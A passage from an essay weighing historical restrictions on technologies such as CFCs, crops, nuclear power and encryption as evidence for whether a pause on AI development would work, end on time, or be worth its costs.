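The losses from delaying a technology sometimes do get attention. People with AIDS in the 1980s knew that companies were testing medicines they could not get, and they organised. In October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters gathered at the FDA's headquarters, and the agency soon gave patients with life-threatening illnesses earlier access to new treatments. AI companies would publicise the losses from a pause, and patients' groups might join them, so those losses would probably get more attention than the ones in Germany did.

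The benefits of a restriction are often just as hard to see. Nobody can name an American who avoided skin cancer because of the Montreal Protocol, or identify a nuclear accident that a restriction prevented. A successful pause on AI would look much like an unnecessary one, which is another reason for supporters to say beforehand what they expect researchers to learn from a pause.

### A few famous cases

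These cases don't show how often restrictions fail. People remember the Swiss crop moratorium because it was repeatedly extended. Suppose governments had passed 100 temporary restrictions, and 90 ended on time and were forgotten while the other ten dragged on and became famous. Someone who studied only the famous ones would conclude that temporary restrictions never end. The cases in this section aren't a representative sample either, because they were chosen for their different outcomes, so we can't estimate the odds that a pause on AI would become permanent by counting rows in the table.

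Selection can also work in the other direction. Many governments banned lead in petrol and asbestos in buildings, but these bans rarely come up in arguments about technology because hardly anyone now complains that they held back progress. Other inventions disappeared unnoticed because a rule made them too expensive to try. To estimate how restrictions usually turn out, researchers would need to list everything that legislators proposed to restrict in some period, including proposals that failed, and follow each one for decades.

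Even that list would be biased in a way that matters for AI, because governments tend to restrict things that their countries can do without. Austria could use hydropower instead of nuclear power, and the superpowers kept testing nuclear weapons underground after they banned other tests in 1963. No modern government has stopped a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, while its economy was rapidly adopting it. The nearest case is perhaps the American export controls on encryption, which restricted software that nearly every business came to need. The government largely gave them up by 2000, after companies complained that foreign rivals were selling encryption products that they could not export themselves.

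Supporters of AI argue that history is a poor guide because no earlier technology was so valuable, while people who fear AI say that none was so dangerous. Judging a pause requires considering both claims together. If AI were a hundred times as valuable as nuclear power and a hundred times as dangerous, a pause would forgo a hundred times as much value and prevent a hundred times as much harm, so whichever was larger for nuclear power would also be larger for AI.

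As Barnett argued, a pause is harder to keep at a larger scale because cheating brings greater gains. A farmer who breaks a crop moratorium gains only a slightly better harvest. The successes in the table therefore probably make pausing AI look easier than it would be.

Scale also affects which mistakes governments can recover from. Although they signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs, the ozone layer is recovering. Thalidomide did terrible harm, but regulators could still take it off the market. In every case in the table, people could act after the damage had started and prevent most of the rest. If the same is true of AI, governments can reasonably wait for clearer evidence before stopping its development. If not, they would have to act on much weaker evidence than they had about CFCs in 1987 and accept the risk of repeating Germany's mistake.
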